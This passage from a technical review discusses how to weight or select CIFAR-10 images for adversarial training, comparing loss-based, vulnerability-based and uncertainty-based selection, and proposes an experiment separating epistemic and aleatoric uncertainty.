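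Li and Spratling favor giving more weight to vulnerable images. They continued training a robust CIFAR-10 network with an extra penalty on the 10% of images in each batch whose loss rose most under attack. The penalty discouraged the network's raw scores from changing between the clean and attacked versions of an image. A stronger penalty made vulnerability more even across the training set and improved robustness on test images, but it lowered clean accuracy. Li and Spratling therefore object to methods that use larger perturbations on images that are already hard to attack.

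The two results may conflict less than they seem, because "hard" and "vulnerable" select different images. If an image is mislabeled, the network gives its recorded label a low probability with or without an attack, so Ge and colleagues would reduce its consistency weight. Its loss may rise only a little under attack, so Li and Spratling would often leave it alone. The two methods would treat an image differently if the network classifies it correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one. Knowing why an image is hard could help, but neither study measures this.

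### Robust active learning

Robust active learning would choose which unlabelled images to label so that robust accuracy improves the most. Mutual information suits this task better than it suits ordinary adversarial training, because the labels are unknown. Scores that need a label, such as loss or MART's weight, can't be used for the same reason. Raina and Gales mention existing methods that choose the images whose prediction changes under the smallest perturbation. These methods find images near the current decision boundary, whether the images are ambiguous or unfamiliar.

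Their own experiment, active adversarial training, is a related test on labelled images. They ranked CIFAR-10 images in three ways, either at random, by the target network's entropy, or by their learned detector, and then continued training the network on attacked versions of the top-ranked images. The detector produced the most robust network at every subset size, and 40% of the images were enough for a competitive gain.

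However, the detector had a considerable advantage over entropy. It had trained on images from the same validation set, using measurements of how easily each could be attacked on three other networks, so its ranking could partly reproduce those measurements. Entropy used only the clean prediction. This method also requires attacking every image on three networks before it saves any attacks on the fourth. The result is good evidence that measured vulnerability helps to choose samples, but weaker evidence that a detector could do so for a new pool of images. The test used PGD with a limit of 0.03, not AutoAttack.

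### The missing comparison

None of these studies ranks training samples by epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately and compares the results with random, loss and margin selection. InfoAT, which Li and Spratling discuss, weights images by mutual information. But this mutual information comes from the information bottleneck, a theory about how much of the input a network's internal features retain, and does not measure disagreement between models.

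A suitable experiment has to account for the strong correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. Their rank correlation on CIFAR-10 is at least 0.93 for most methods. At 0.93, about 83% of the images in the top 30% by one score would also be in the top 30% by the other, if the scores were jointly normal after rescaling. Two networks trained on such similar selections would probably have similar robust accuracy, even if the kind of uncertainty mattered a great deal.

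The experiment could run as follows:

1. Split the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts. For each part, adversarially train an ensemble of five networks on the other four, so that no network scores an image it has trained on. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that ensembles separated the two uncertainties best overall.
2. Compute expected entropy, mutual information, predictive entropy, loss and margin for every image, both clean and after an attack on the ensemble's averaged prediction.
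3. Group images with similar expected entropy, and select those with the highest mutual information in each group. Make a second selection with the lowest. Then reverse the roles of the two scores.
4. Make further selections of the same size at random and by each of the other scores, with the same number of images per class.
5. Train new networks that attack only the selected images, with the same PGD settings and number of updates for every selection. Test them with AutoAttack.

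A second run should include images with known problems, such as wrong labels on 5% of the images and ambiguous images like those Weiss and colleagues generated. It would show how many of these images each score selects and whether attacking them lowers robust accuracy.

The differences between selections may be small. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the sampling error on 10,000 test images is half a percentage point, and variation between training runs adds to it. Comparing selections would therefore require training several networks on each, with different random seeds.

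If images with high mutual information produced more robust networks than images with low mutual information and the same expected entropy, that would directly support separating the two uncertainties. If selecting by loss or margin worked equally well, there would be little reason to train an ensemble. Scoring in this design requires 25 networks, each trained on 80% of the data, which takes as much compute as 20 full training runs. Attacking only 30% of the images would save about 62% of one run, so even a clear success would save compute only if a score that needs much less compute could reproduce the ranking.
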